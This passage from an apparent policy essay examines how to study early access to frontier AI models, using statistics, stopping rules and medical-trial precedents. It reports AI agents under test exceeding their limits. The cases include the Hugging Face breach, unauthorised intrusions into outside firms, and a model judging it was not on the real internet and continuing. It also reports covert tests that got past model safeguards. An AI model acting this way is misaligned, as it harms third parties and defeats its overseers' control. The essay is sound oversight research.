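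The researchers randomised 5,960 people, but the survey results come from only 460 conversations. Most of the losses were the about 4,300 people who never started, and they couldn't have been reacting to a version they hadn't seen. The share who started was also similar in the two groups, at about 27% and 28%. Their absence limits the result to people keen enough to begin, but it leaves the comparison fair.

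The exclusions made after people started are more worrying. The researchers removed conversations that were empty, off the subject or begun in the wrong part of the app, keeping 37% of those with the plain chatbot and 46% of those with the guided versions. If the plain chatbot let more people drift off the subject, removing those conversations hides one of its faults. If it drove away less interested people, those who remained may have been unusually motivated. Analysing everyone who started would have been safer.

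Three doctors who rated a sample of the conversations also preferred the guided versions, but Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the doctors' ratings and the patients'. A programme that collected only testimonials would therefore have learned little about the medical quality of what people received.

The other trial, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomised 13,917 Fitbit users among five chatbots that suggested possible causes for their symptoms. The chatbots that interviewed people before suggesting a cause were about 28% more accurate on average than one that let users lead the conversation. The researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people (9%) who reported a diagnosis from a health professional.

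These two trials show that the design of a service can matter a great deal when the underlying model stays the same. Like other trials set up this way, they can't show whether the chatbots leave people better off than a web search or a leaflet would.

### Can novices do laboratory biology with AI?

Some trials test for dangerous abilities instead of benefits. By early 2025, AI systems were beating human experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work.

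The Active Site trial, the eight-week study of 153 novices mentioned earlier, tested this in the summer of 2025. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which are ordinary molecular biology steps also needed to build a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. According to METR's post, AI showed some signs of helping with individual steps.

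With 153 people in two nearly equal groups, those percentages mean four successes against five. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly minus nine to plus six percentage points. Even if AI nearly doubled the novices' success rate, the trial would probably not have detected it. The result does make it unlikely that AI in mid-2025 turned most beginners into competent virologists, which would have been a reasonable fear based on the test scores alone.

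The result surprised most of the experts and professional forecasters who had made predictions about it, and some lowered their estimates of the risk. The trial also settled a disagreement about how much novices could do with only the internet, which is the baseline for any estimate of uplift. A developer could learn from its logs that people ask about biology, but not whether those people then succeed in the lab, or whether they would have succeeded with a search engine.

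The trial may underestimate what a determined person could do. About 40% of participants never uploaded a photograph to the AI, although a picture of a failed experiment may be the quickest way to get help with it. People might also use the models better with more practice, or with tools built later. The trial covered only novices, so it did not test whether AI helps a team of experts to design something new. The organiser who wrote the post expects that to be much harder to study, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for novel research.

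Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the trial, so its result is a reference point for mid-2025. Repeating the trial with a current model would be more informative than the first trial, because the researchers could compare the two results.

### Which products were already on sale?

METR and Active Site tested AI that anyone could already buy. Their results could inform decisions about safeguards or the next model, but came too late to affect the original release. The UK government also evaluated a commercial product, to decide whether to keep paying for it.

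Penda and Google tested services that were not on general sale but used models that were. This middle position is useful because the model's developer already knows roughly how it behaves, and the organisation running the trial can still change or abandon the service. AVA was similar, as a new service from an institution that didn't make the underlying technology.

Microsoft's experiment is the closest of these studies to a developer randomising early access. But its full results appeared in 2025, long after Copilot went on general sale, so they were more useful to customers than to Microsoft's launch team.

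## Can an early-access study detect rare or severe harm?

Suppose 3,000 people use a new model for several months and nobody comes to harm. The developer can't conclude that the model is safe, but it can calculate how dangerous the model could still be. If the model harms each user with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no harm among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time solves

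(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a study of n users finds no cases of harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harm is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 users, the limit is 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%. If 100 million people then get the model, the study's result is still compatible with harm to up to 100,000 of them.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major blood vessel injury. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%.

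Even these limits can be too optimistic. The rule assumes that users are independent, but 3,000 users might be 75 programmers in each of 40 hospitals. If the harm depends on how a hospital has set up its systems, the study effectively has 40 observations and the limit is about 7%. The rule also assumes that someone would notice the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any "zero events" claim to check how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long. If researchers detect only a fifth of cases, 3,000 users count as 600, and the limit rises to 0.5%.

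An upper limit is also a poor estimate of the likely harm. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend combining the absence of cases with earlier evidence, and warn that deliberately cautious estimates can lead to poor decisions. Suppose laboratory tests suggest a harm rate of 1 in 20,000, and the developer gives them as much weight as 20,000 users without a case. After 3,000 more users without a case, its estimate falls to about 1 in 23,000, or 4,300 people among 100 million. That is far below the upper limit of 100,000, but the estimate is low almost entirely because of the laboratory tests.

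If one of the 3,000 users is harmed, the developer knows that the harm is real but has little idea how common it is. *First time seeing a rare event* (2023) gives a 95% interval of about 0.1/n to 4.7/n for the rate of harm in this case. Among 100 million users, that is about 3,000 to 157,000 people.

### Why more users help little with catastrophes

| How often the harm occurs | Chance that 3,000 users show a case | Users needed for a 95% chance of a case | Cases among 100 million users |
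|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 users | almost 100% | 300 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.03% | 30 million | 10 |

A developer that expands early access from 300 users to 3,000 can find many faults it would otherwise have missed. But for a harm that occurs once in 10 million users, the same expansion raises the chance of seeing a case only from 0.003% to 0.03%. Missing the harm would matter little if it were a lost file, but ten successful attacks on power grids would be a disaster. A study large enough to detect that risk would need 30 million users and would cause three attacks on average.

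### Vetted users are unlikely to be attackers

Most vetted users, like Glasswing's partners, are unlikely to misuse a model, so finding no misuse among them is weak evidence about how other people would use it. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public would use a hacking model to attack someone, and vetting reduces that to one in a million. A study of 3,000 vetted users would then include 0.003 attackers on average, while a general release to 100 million people would reach 10,000.

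Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe the same problem in hiring. An employer mostly sees the performance of people it hired, so its records alone don't show how the people it rejected would have performed. More accurate predictions about the people it hired don't solve this problem.

Testers can learn more by posing as attackers. In 2026, the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that all four showed their safety restrictions at first but eventually produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT. A covert test can show what a persistent person can get from a model, but not how many people would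 try or whether the information would help them more than a search engine would.

Vetting also applies to the account holder, who may not be the person using the account. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key it used to access AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. The key worked only for public models, but a stolen key to a restricted model would give access to the kind of user that vetting was meant to exclude.

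### Some harms need a crowd

Penda's clinical assistant slowed down only when many clinicians used it at once. Similarly, an open-source maintainer may cope with ten good security reports from one early user, but if a thousand companies scan the same project, the important reports may get lost among the rest. A study of that one early user would show the ten useful reports but not the overload.

The opportunities for harm can grow much faster than the number of users. Suppose a harm occurs when two users' agents interact badly, for example by repeatedly undoing each other's changes to a shared database. If the number of users grows from 3,000 to 100 million, or about 33,000-fold, the number of possible pairs grows about a billion-fold, from about 4.5 million to about 5 quadrillion. Most of these pairs would never interact, but the study would still have seen only a tiny share of those that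 did.

Agents can also act together. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and AI models, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). A study that gave each participant one agent could not have shown what hundreds of them would do together. A developer can learn more about large groups of agents by giving access to every hospital in one region, but this won't reveal effects that appear only at national scale.

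### The people harmed may not be in the study

In several incidents in 2026, including the Hugging Face breach, AI agents under test entered the systems of outside organisations. OpenAI's agents also reached other third parties, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Abdullahi's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports that UK researchers counted 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents in tests that involved real outside systems.

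For *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation, or about one run in 23,500. At this rate, a study of 3,000 runs would have an 88% chance of finding no such case. The true chance is probably higher, because four of the six runs came from the same test and affected the same organisation.

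The six runs affected three organisations. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had noticed. India's cybersecurity agency reported the same pattern in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). AI models under test had read confidential records at Indian organisations. None of these organisations detected the intrusion, and the agency learned of every case from the AI companies. If the developers had waited for complaints, they would have recorded no harm.

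These incidents happened in tests, so they don't give an incident rate for early access. Anthropic had told its models to break into a target and had switched off the safeguards it uses for released models. Some incidents also had a common cause. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents in tests overseen by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive blamed a configuration error. A hospital's use of a coding model under ordinary safeguards probably carries much less risk per task than these tests did.

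But an early-access study could miss this kind of harm completely. Suppose an agent helps a hospital repair flaws a week faster but also enters a supplier's system without permission. If the study measured only participants' repair times, the hospital would count as a success. To catch the intrusion, the developer has to record which outside systems the agent contacts and check whether it had permission. Outsiders also need an address for reporting problems, though many won't know they have a problem to report.

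### What monitored access can do

A monitored programme can get much more information from 3,000 users, although it can't make them represent 100 million. Most basically, the developer knows the denominator (the number of users or tasks) and can therefore report rates, as in the hospital example. Drug regulators also care about the denominator. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

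The developer also has to decide in advance what counts as an adverse event, or it may be tempted to reclassify an embarrassing case as a misunderstanding. *Effect and safety of Yiqi-Shengjin granules in hypertension management*, a protocol for a drug trial, requires researchers to report any adverse event within 24 hours and to judge whether the drug definitely, probably or possibly caused it. An AI protocol could count it as an adverse event any time an agent uses an account without permission, even if it does no damage.

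Monitored access detects harm best when the logs show the cause. Hospitals have outages without any AI involvement, so it is often hard to tell whether the model contributed to one. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* dealt with the same problem for a painkiller. The researchers expected some of its 1,250 patients to develop liver problems for other reasons, so they added comparison groups. Without a control group, monitored access is therefore better at detecting intrusions by an agent than at detecting a modest rise in ordinary outages.

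Near misses can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the 3,000 users report 12 near misses and no accidents, and experience with earlier tools suggests one accident for every 50 near misses. The expected accident rate is then

12 ÷ 3,000 ÷ 50 = 0.008%,

or 8,000 people among 100 million. The ratio of one to 50 may be wrong for a new model, but the near misses still give the developer something to investigate. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

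Someone also has to read the logs. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April 2026, but the company began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own breach. It identified all three incidents by the next day. The logs already existed, so a scheduled review might have found the first incident months earlier.

People can't read every session, and METR president Chris Painter told a US Senate hearing that companies already rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Reviewers can check these monitors by reading a random sample of the sessions they didn't flag. If reviewers read 500 of 100,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6%, or 600 missed cases. That limit is too high if each case could be an intrusion, so they would need a larger sample, or one concentrated on sessions where the agent contacted outside systems.

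Finally, the developer can widen access in steps. Suppose a model harms one user in 10,000. An immediate release to 100 million people would harm 10,000 of them. If the developer instead starts with 3,000 users and then adds 30,000, the model would harm about three people by the end of the second step, and the developer would have at least a 95% chance of seeing a case. But stepwise release helps only if the harm appears before the next step and the first case isn't a catastrophe.

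### When should a study stop?

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach that it had missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs in the preceding weeks. A stopping rule can make such failures less likely by setting in advance which events pause the study and who has to act. A single severe event should be enough to pause it. After the Indian incidents, India's cybersecurity agency advised developers to stop a run automatically if an agent contacts third-party systems, and to give an independent operator the power to end it, according to The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*.

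An early-access study needs a cut-off number of cases for each harm that also happens without the model. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938 and Effects on Biomarkers*, a trial of a probiotic in healthy adults, used experts' estimates of the normal risks to set cut-offs for 30 people followed for 56 days. The trial would have been paused after 29 cases of fever but after only three of sepsis, because fever is far more common in the general population. Each cut-off was set to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk was more than twice the normal one, and lower cut-offs were used for checks after every ten participants.

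Frequent checks can cause false alarms. Suppose 60 hospitals together have one outage a week on average, and the model has no effect on outages. A panel decides to suspend access after any week with three or more. The chance of this happening by luck in a given week is 8%, which sounds acceptable. But over 16 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.92¹⁶ ≈ 74%.

The panel could raise the threshold to five outages in a week, which would reduce the chance of a false alarm over the whole study to about 6%. But if the model doubled the number of outages, the panel would have only a 58% chance of noticing, compared with almost 100% under the lower threshold. The panel could also add up the outages over all 16 weeks and investigate if there were 24 or more. This would detect a doubling 94% of the time and cause a false alarm 4% of the time, but only at the end of the study. A sensible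 protocol might use the weekly rule for sudden failures and the total for slower ones.

In medical trials, these judgments are often made by an independent data and safety monitoring board, a small group that usually includes doctors and a statistician and has no stake in whether the treatment succeeds. The board can see how each group is doing, but the researchers running the trial can't, so early results don't influence how they treat participants. The board then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. In the probiotic trial, reaching a cut-off would have paused the study for the board to review, so a false alarm alone wouldn't have ended it.

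An early-access programme could have a similar board, with security experts, a statistician and someone to represent people outside the study. The nearest equivalent so far may be OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes. The four get "deep access" to internal models and systems, and some will also see training data or monitoring records. A monitoring board would need that access and a guarantee that the developer would suspend the programme when the board asked.

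### Should simulations and experts come first?

Giving a model to users seems a reckless way to find out whether it could help someone attack a power grid. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that developers should test for dangerous capabilities even before their own staff use a model widely, because someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model itself could do harm before release. An early-access study starts too late to prevent such harm.

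Simulations can also produce rare situations on demand. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Giving the models to users and waiting for an attack would have been an irresponsible way to test this.

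But the simulation had no human defenders or real users, and the models' safeguards were off, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Laboratory results can poorly predict what people achieve with a model, as the Active Site trial of novices in biology showed. Laboratory tests can also miss uses that nobody thought to test, like those OpenAI discovered among GPT-3's customers.

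Expert testers also often have too little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. It argues that more time and deeper access would help testers find dangerous capabilities they would otherwise miss.

The 2026 incidents complicate the case for testing first, because the tests harmed outsiders. Sealing a test off completely makes it safer but less realistic. Irregular's chief executive and AISI have both argued for giving some models controlled access to realistic online environments. A model may also behave differently if it believes it is in a simulation. In Anthropic's incidents, one model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another recognised that it might be on the real internet but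 then decided that it was not.

Each method is better at answering a different question. Simulations and experts can show whether a model is able to do something dangerous, and how often it does so in a given situation. Early access can show how often that situation arises and what people do next. Suppose an agent causes serious harm only when someone gives it the wrong permissions by mistake. Among 3,000 early users, this mistake happens six times, or once per 500 users. In 10,000 simulated runs with the wrong permissions, the agent causes harm 50 times, or once per 200 runs. Together, these suggest a rate of

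1/500 × 1/200 = 1/100,000,

or 1,000 people among 100 million. With only six mistakes to count, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 400 to 2,200, even if the simulation is perfectly realistic. But the developer would need 300,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such case directly.

The same calculation doesn't help a study of deliberate attacks, because vetted users reveal almost nothing about how often the public would attempt one. If experts find that a model can enable a catastrophe and that its safeguards don't prevent this, an early-access programme without incidents is no reason to release it.

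## What does medicine's experience with access before approval show?

US patients normally get a new drug only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has concluded from trials that it is safe and works. There are three main exceptions for people with serious illnesses.

| Route | Who qualifies | Who decides | What the FDA learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded access: use of an unapproved medical product for treatment outside a clinical trial | Patients with a serious or life-threatening illness who have no comparable treatment and can't join a trial | The doctor, the company, the FDA and an ethics board | Serious unexpected side effects, and a summary of how the treatment went |
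| Right to try (2018) | Patients with a life-threatening illness who have tried the approved treatments and can't join a trial of the drug, which must have completed its first safety trial | The doctor and the company | A yearly count of patients and doses, with the uses and any known serious side effects |
| Accelerated approval (1992) | Anyone with the serious condition that the drug treats | The FDA, on early evidence | Progress reports and results from later trials, which the company has to run |

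Right to try takes the decision away from the FDA and the ethics board, and they learn very little from it. The yearly count doesn't include whether patients got better. If a patient does badly, the FDA generally can't count this against the drug when it considers approval, unless the outcome is critical to judging safety. This rule makes companies more willing to supply a drug, but it also means the FDA ignores some of the evidence.

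Accelerated approval puts a drug on general sale because it improves an early sign, such as tumour size, that probably predicts a longer or better life. The company then has to confirm the benefit, but companies often fail to finish the studies they promise. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a survey of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments (31%) to run further studies. Since late 2022, the FDA has been able to require that the confirming trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while the company still needs that approval.

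### 94,287 patients and no control group

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from an infection. It contains their antibodies, so in early 2020 many doctors hoped it would help people with COVID-19. In April the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, opened an expanded access programme for adults in hospital who had severe COVID-19 or were likely to develop it. *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the programme started with approval for 5,000 patients and grew with demand. By 23 August it had enrolled 105,717 people at 2,211 hospitals, and 94,287 of them had received plasma.

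The programme provided monitored access, with a written protocol, standard forms that doctors filled in at fixed times, and an independent safety board. It showed that plasma rarely caused serious immediate harm. Reviewers linked 597 serious reactions to plasma, fewer than one per 100 transfusions. They could identify these without a control group because a reaction within six hours of a transfusion often has an obvious cause.

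Slower harms are harder to see. In CONCOR-1, a randomised trial described in *Convalescent plasma for hospitalized patients with COVID-19*, serious adverse events were more common in the plasma group than in the control group. Without a control group, doctors could easily have blamed these events on COVID-19.

The US programme also couldn't show whether plasma worked. About 25% of its patients died within 30 days, but nobody knew how many would have died without plasma. According to *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)*, the protocol for a separate randomised trial, the programme was mainly meant to provide access. To look for a benefit, researchers compared patients who happened to receive plasma high in antibodies with patients who received plasma low in antibodies.

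The results for convalescent plasma looked promising. *Convalescent plasma antibody levels and the risk of death* covers 3,082 patients. In the high-antibody group 22.3% died, compared with 27.4% in the medium group and 29.6% in the low group. Among patients who weren't on a ventilator, the risk of death was about a third lower with high-antibody plasma than with low. Among those on a ventilator there was no clear difference, according to a summary by the University of Washington (2021).

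But patients weren't randomly assigned to high- or low-antibody plasma. Death rates across the programme fell from 36% among patients in April to 22% among those in June, probably in part because doctors were getting better at treating the disease. Suppose three quarters of the high-antibody patients had come in June and the rest in April, and the reverse for the low-antibody patients. Even if the plasma did nothing, the two groups' death rates would then have differed by about seven percentage points, almost exactly the gap the researchers found. They adjusted for the differences they had recorded, which can correct for something like the date but not for differences they hadn't recorded.

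The comparison also had no untreated group. If high-antibody plasma did nothing and low-antibody plasma did harm, the figures would look the same. The randomised trials pooled with CONCOR-1 provide weak evidence for this. Their death rates were 3% lower with high-antibody plasma and 25% higher with unselected plasma, although both differences could be due to chance.

Johns Hopkins' *Effect of Convalescent Plasma on Mortality among Hospitalized Patients with COVID-19* describes an earlier analysis of the programme that also found fewer deaths among patients who got plasma within three days of diagnosis. On 23 August 2020, the FDA authorised emergency use of plasma, which ended the need for the programme. FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn announced that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. He had mistaken a relative difference between two groups that both got plasma for an absolute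 benefit over no plasma, and he conceded the error the next day.

### What RECOVERY found

RECOVERY, a UK trial of several COVID-19 treatments, began testing plasma on 28 May 2020. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* (Abani, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) reports that the trial randomly assigned 11,558 patients to usual care with or without high-antibody plasma. Within 28 days, 24% of patients in each group had died (1,399 of 5,795 with plasma and 1,408 of 5,763 without). The confidence interval ran from 7% fewer deaths with plasma to 7% more, or less than two deaths per 100 patients in either direction. Plasma also didn't get patients home sooner or keep them off ventilators.

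Ten smaller randomised trials, with only 1,495 patients in total, had together suggested 23% fewer deaths, with a confidence interval from 43% fewer to 4% more. Adding the RECOVERY trial's results reduced the estimate to 2% fewer deaths. So the small trials could also have misled doctors who ignored the confidence interval.

RECOVERY closed its plasma comparison in January 2021, the day after its monitoring committee advised that enrolling more patients was unlikely to change the result. In March, the board of another trial recommended stopping it because of RECOVERY's result, according to *A randomized placebo-controlled trial of convalescent plasma for adults hospitalized with COVID-19*.

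Some supporters of plasma weren't persuaded. Casadevall, Dragotakes and colleagues (2021), several of whom had worked on the US programme, asked in *Convalescent Plasma Use in the United States was inversely correlated with COVID-19 Mortality* whether hesitancy about plasma had led to deaths. A national correlation has the same weakness as a before-and-after comparison, since other treatments changed too. But RECOVERY doesn't rule out a small benefit, and it tested only people already in hospital. In a later US outpatient trial, 2.9% of those given high-antibody plasma soon after infection were hospitalised, compared with 6.3% of the control group. Plasma may therefore work if given early, which the US programme couldn't have shown because it also treated only hospital patients.

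Senefeld and colleagues defend the programme as a way to reach people trials would have missed. Trials were slow to start and ran at few hospitals, while the programme included many hospitals in small towns, and 37% of its patients were Hispanic. This is a good argument for broad access but a weaker one against a lottery, because RECOVERY also ran during the emergency, at 177 hospital organisations, with short online forms and few exclusions.

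By the time RECOVERY began testing plasma, the US programme had already enrolled roughly twice as many patients as RECOVERY's plasma trial ever would. Even the programme's original 5,000 places would have been enough for a useful trial. Randomly assigning half of those patients to receive plasma would have given an 80% chance of detecting a fall of three to four percentage points in the death rate. The programme enrolled more than 5,000 people in April, so an answer might have come by the summer. A lottery would also have been a fair way to share plasma while hospitals were still organising supplies. In April, 18% of enrolled patients had no recorded transfusion.

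### AIDS activists and the parallel track

AIDS activists had made the opposite case in the 1980s. In 1986, researchers tested the drug AZT against a placebo in 282 patients. They stopped the trial early, after 19 people had died on the placebo and one on AZT. Activists, including many in the group ACT UP, argued that it was cruel to offer dying people a chance of treatment only if they accepted that they might be randomly assigned a placebo. They also objected that trials excluded many women and drug users.

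They also argued that such trials produced bad data. Some participants had their capsules analysed to find out whether they were on the placebo. Some shared pills so that everyone got at least a little of the drug, which meant the control group couldn't show what happens without it.

In 1989, the FDA allowed people who couldn't take AZT or join a trial to get another drug, ddI, while it was still in trials. The US government made this a formal policy, called the parallel track, in 1992. The one drug that went through it, stavudine, reached more than 10,000 people. Its maker randomly assigned them to one of two doses, so researchers could compare the doses fairly while everyone got the drug. This comparison couldn't show whether stavudine was better than nothing, but separate trials could study its benefits. Google used the same design when it gave everyone a chatbot and randomised which version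 they got.

Some of the activists' experience weighs against faster access. The placebo trial they hated showed doctors that AZT could extend lives, and a later trial found that giving the drug to people without symptoms brought no lasting survival benefit. By 1994, some activists in the Treatment Action Group were asking the FDA not to rush saquinavir's approval, because they feared that nobody would then find out how well it worked.

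A newer version of the parallel track exists for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The ACT for ALS law of 2021 authorised up to $100 million a year, part of it for expanded access programmes that collect research data from people who can't join trials. These patients are often sicker than trial participants, so the data can show how a drug affects people whom trials leave out. But these programmes have no control group, so it is hard to tell whether the drug slowed the disease, as it was with the plasma programme.

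### Does open access drain trials?

If people can get a drug anyway, they have less reason to join a trial that might withhold it. Expanded access programmes therefore mustn't interfere with the trials that a drug's approval depends on.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. More than 20,000 people got ddI outside trials, yet one of its main trials enrolled 913 people and its results appeared in 1992. The rules probably helped, because they limited access outside trials to people who couldn't join one. Breast cancer treatment in the 1990s is a worse precedent. Tens of thousands of American women had high-dose chemotherapy followed by transplants of their own bone marrow or blood stem cells, mostly outside trials. The trials recruited so slowly that it took most of the decade to learn that the treatment didn't help women live longer.

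Senefeld and colleagues say the plasma programme was designed for hospitals that weren't part of a trial or couldn't support one. But any US hospital could register, and 54% of the patients were at university-affiliated hospitals. Those hospitals alone enrolled almost five times as many people as RECOVERY did. This suggests that the US had enough patients for trials at hospitals accustomed to research. It doesn't prove that the programme took patients from trials, since many of the hospitals may have had no plasma trial to offer.

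RECOVERY could control access to its plasma, which came from the UK's four public blood services. Only 17 of the 5,763 people in the control group received any. Early-access programmes have a similar advantage, because a developer controls access to a model until its general release.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Under approval regulation, a company has to test a product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for regulating frontier AI this way. Carpenter and Ezell are more cautious because they think AI doesn't yet meet the conditions that make drug approval work, though it might in time.

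A drug is normally the same molecule for every patient, so researchers can pool results from thousands of people. A model's behaviour can change when a customer trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it's then unclear whether old results still apply. Plasma offers some reassurance because it also varied between donors. RECOVERY dealt with this by setting a minimum antibody level. When a new variant of the virus spread during the trial, the researchers compared patients from before and after 1 December 2020 and found no sign that the effect had changed. Researchers running an AI trial can likewise define which versions and tools count, and check for a change after each update.

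A model's many uses are harder to deal with. Drug regulators usually know where to look for harm, such as in the liver, and can count how often it occurs. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can list all the harms of a frontier model, let alone give each a probability. RECOVERY could use death as its main outcome because everyone agreed that it mattered most. A trial of a coding model in hospitals would have no agreed main outcome for the model as a whole.

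The comparison is weakest where a model can harm other people. The activists' argument was so powerful because a dying patient who tries an unproven drug takes most of the risk personally. A hospital that gets a hacking model early may urgently need to repair its software, but it also creates risks for strangers and can't consent on their behalf. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that a failed drug mostly goes unused, while someone could steal a failed model and use it. Right to try is therefore a poor guide for models that can help people attack others, even if it suits some drugs.

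The case for a control group holds despite these differences. Plasma researchers knew which outcome mattered and usually learned within a month whether a patient had died. AI developers often lack both advantages, so they have more reason to choose a comparison before access begins.

The parallel track also applies to AI, if the model is safe enough for all its users. A developer could randomise the hospitals that qualify for a trial and offer monitored access to those that can't take part, for instance because they lack old repair records. It shouldn't offer the same access to hospitals that merely dislike being assigned at random, or it may end up with no trial.

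The plasma programme grew from 5,000 planned patients to more than 105,000 because doctors wanted plasma, before anyone knew whether it worked. A developer whose customers are asking for a new model will feel the same pressure to expand access. It will find that pressure easier to resist if it has published in advance what the first group's results must show before it admits a second.

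## Is it ethical to randomise access or to study the people who get it?

In the control half of Penda Health's rollout, AI Consult could flag a dangerous prescription and store the warning without showing it to any clinician. This will trouble anyone who believes the warnings help patients. A lottery for early access raises the same worry, because some applicants go without a tool so that everyone can learn what it does.

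### Does a lottery withhold something useful?

The case against a lottery is that the developer could give a particular hospital a tool that probably helps, but refuses because it wants a control group. That hospital then loses out for the sake of knowledge that mostly benefits others.

Randomising access often doesn't reduce the number of hospitals that get the tool, because places are already scarce and a lottery only decides which hospitals wait. Server capacity, security checks and the risk of misuse are real limits on places. But if a developer could safely serve every qualified hospital and admits only half of them to get a comparison, it is withholding the tool from the rest.

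The case for randomising then has to rely on equipoise, which means that informed people as a group are uncertain which arm of a study is better for participants, even if individuals have strong hunches. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* describes a survey of 75 clinicians in Pakistan about a talking therapy for young people at risk of self-harm. The researchers wanted to know whether the clinicians were uncertain enough as a group to justify a trial, despite their personal preferences. Before assigning access at random, a developer could similarly ask outside security experts which group they would want their own hospital to be in.

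Those experts may all agree that a model finds flaws and still be unsure about its net benefit, since every finding takes up staff time and a bad patch can shut down a ward. Penda's experience shows that someone can think a model's advice is good and still reasonably be uncertain about its effect on patients. Before the rollout, Penda's staff audited 100 outputs from an earlier version of AI Consult. Korom and colleagues report that the staff gave 85 of them one of the top two marks and judged none unsafe. Yet the second trial of the later version found no measurable effect on patients.

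Equipoise concerns only the participants. Experts might be evenly divided on whether a hacking model helps the hospitals that try it, but still agree that it endangers everyone else. In that case, equipoise would justify choosing between hospitals by lottery, but it wouldn't justify giving any of them the model.

The hospitals that wait also do unpaid work for the study by logging their repairs. In return, the developer should at least promise them access after the study if the model proves safe and useful, and offer it sooner if the monitoring panel finds that the group with access is clearly better off.

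### A water company that needs the tool now

Suppose attackers are breaking into water companies through a flaw that the model can repair. A company without the model suffers a serious breach every five months on average, and a company with it every 20 months. Making 60 companies wait 16 weeks, or about 3.7 months, would then cause

60 × (1/5 − 1/20) × 3.7 ≈ 33 extra breaches.

No informed person would be uncertain whether access is better than waiting in this case, and the developer should give every company access as fast as it safely can. A trial is much easier to defend in a quieter period, when the model might reduce breaches from one every 25 years per company to one every 33. The same wait would then cause about 0.2 extra breaches across all 60 companies, and that estimate would be uncertain.

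Most programmes will have a mixture of urgent and ordinary applicants. Suppose 20 of the 120 hospitals in the earlier protocol are in immediate danger. The developer can give them monitored access at once and draw lots among the other 100 for the remaining 40 places. The smallest difference in repair time that the trial can reliably detect rises only from about 2.9 days to 3.2. An emergency route therefore weakens the study only slightly, although the result won't cover hospitals under attack. The route needs a strict test, such as evidence that attackers are already using a flaw in software the hospital runs, because otherwise every applicant will claim to be urgent.

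A stepped-wedge design is right when the developer is confident enough to give every hospital the model but can't connect them all at once. Some hospitals have to wait, and randomising the order is a fair way to decide which. If they could all start at the same time, the design is harder to justify, because a developer that has already decided to give them all the model can hardly claim to be unsure whether they should have it.

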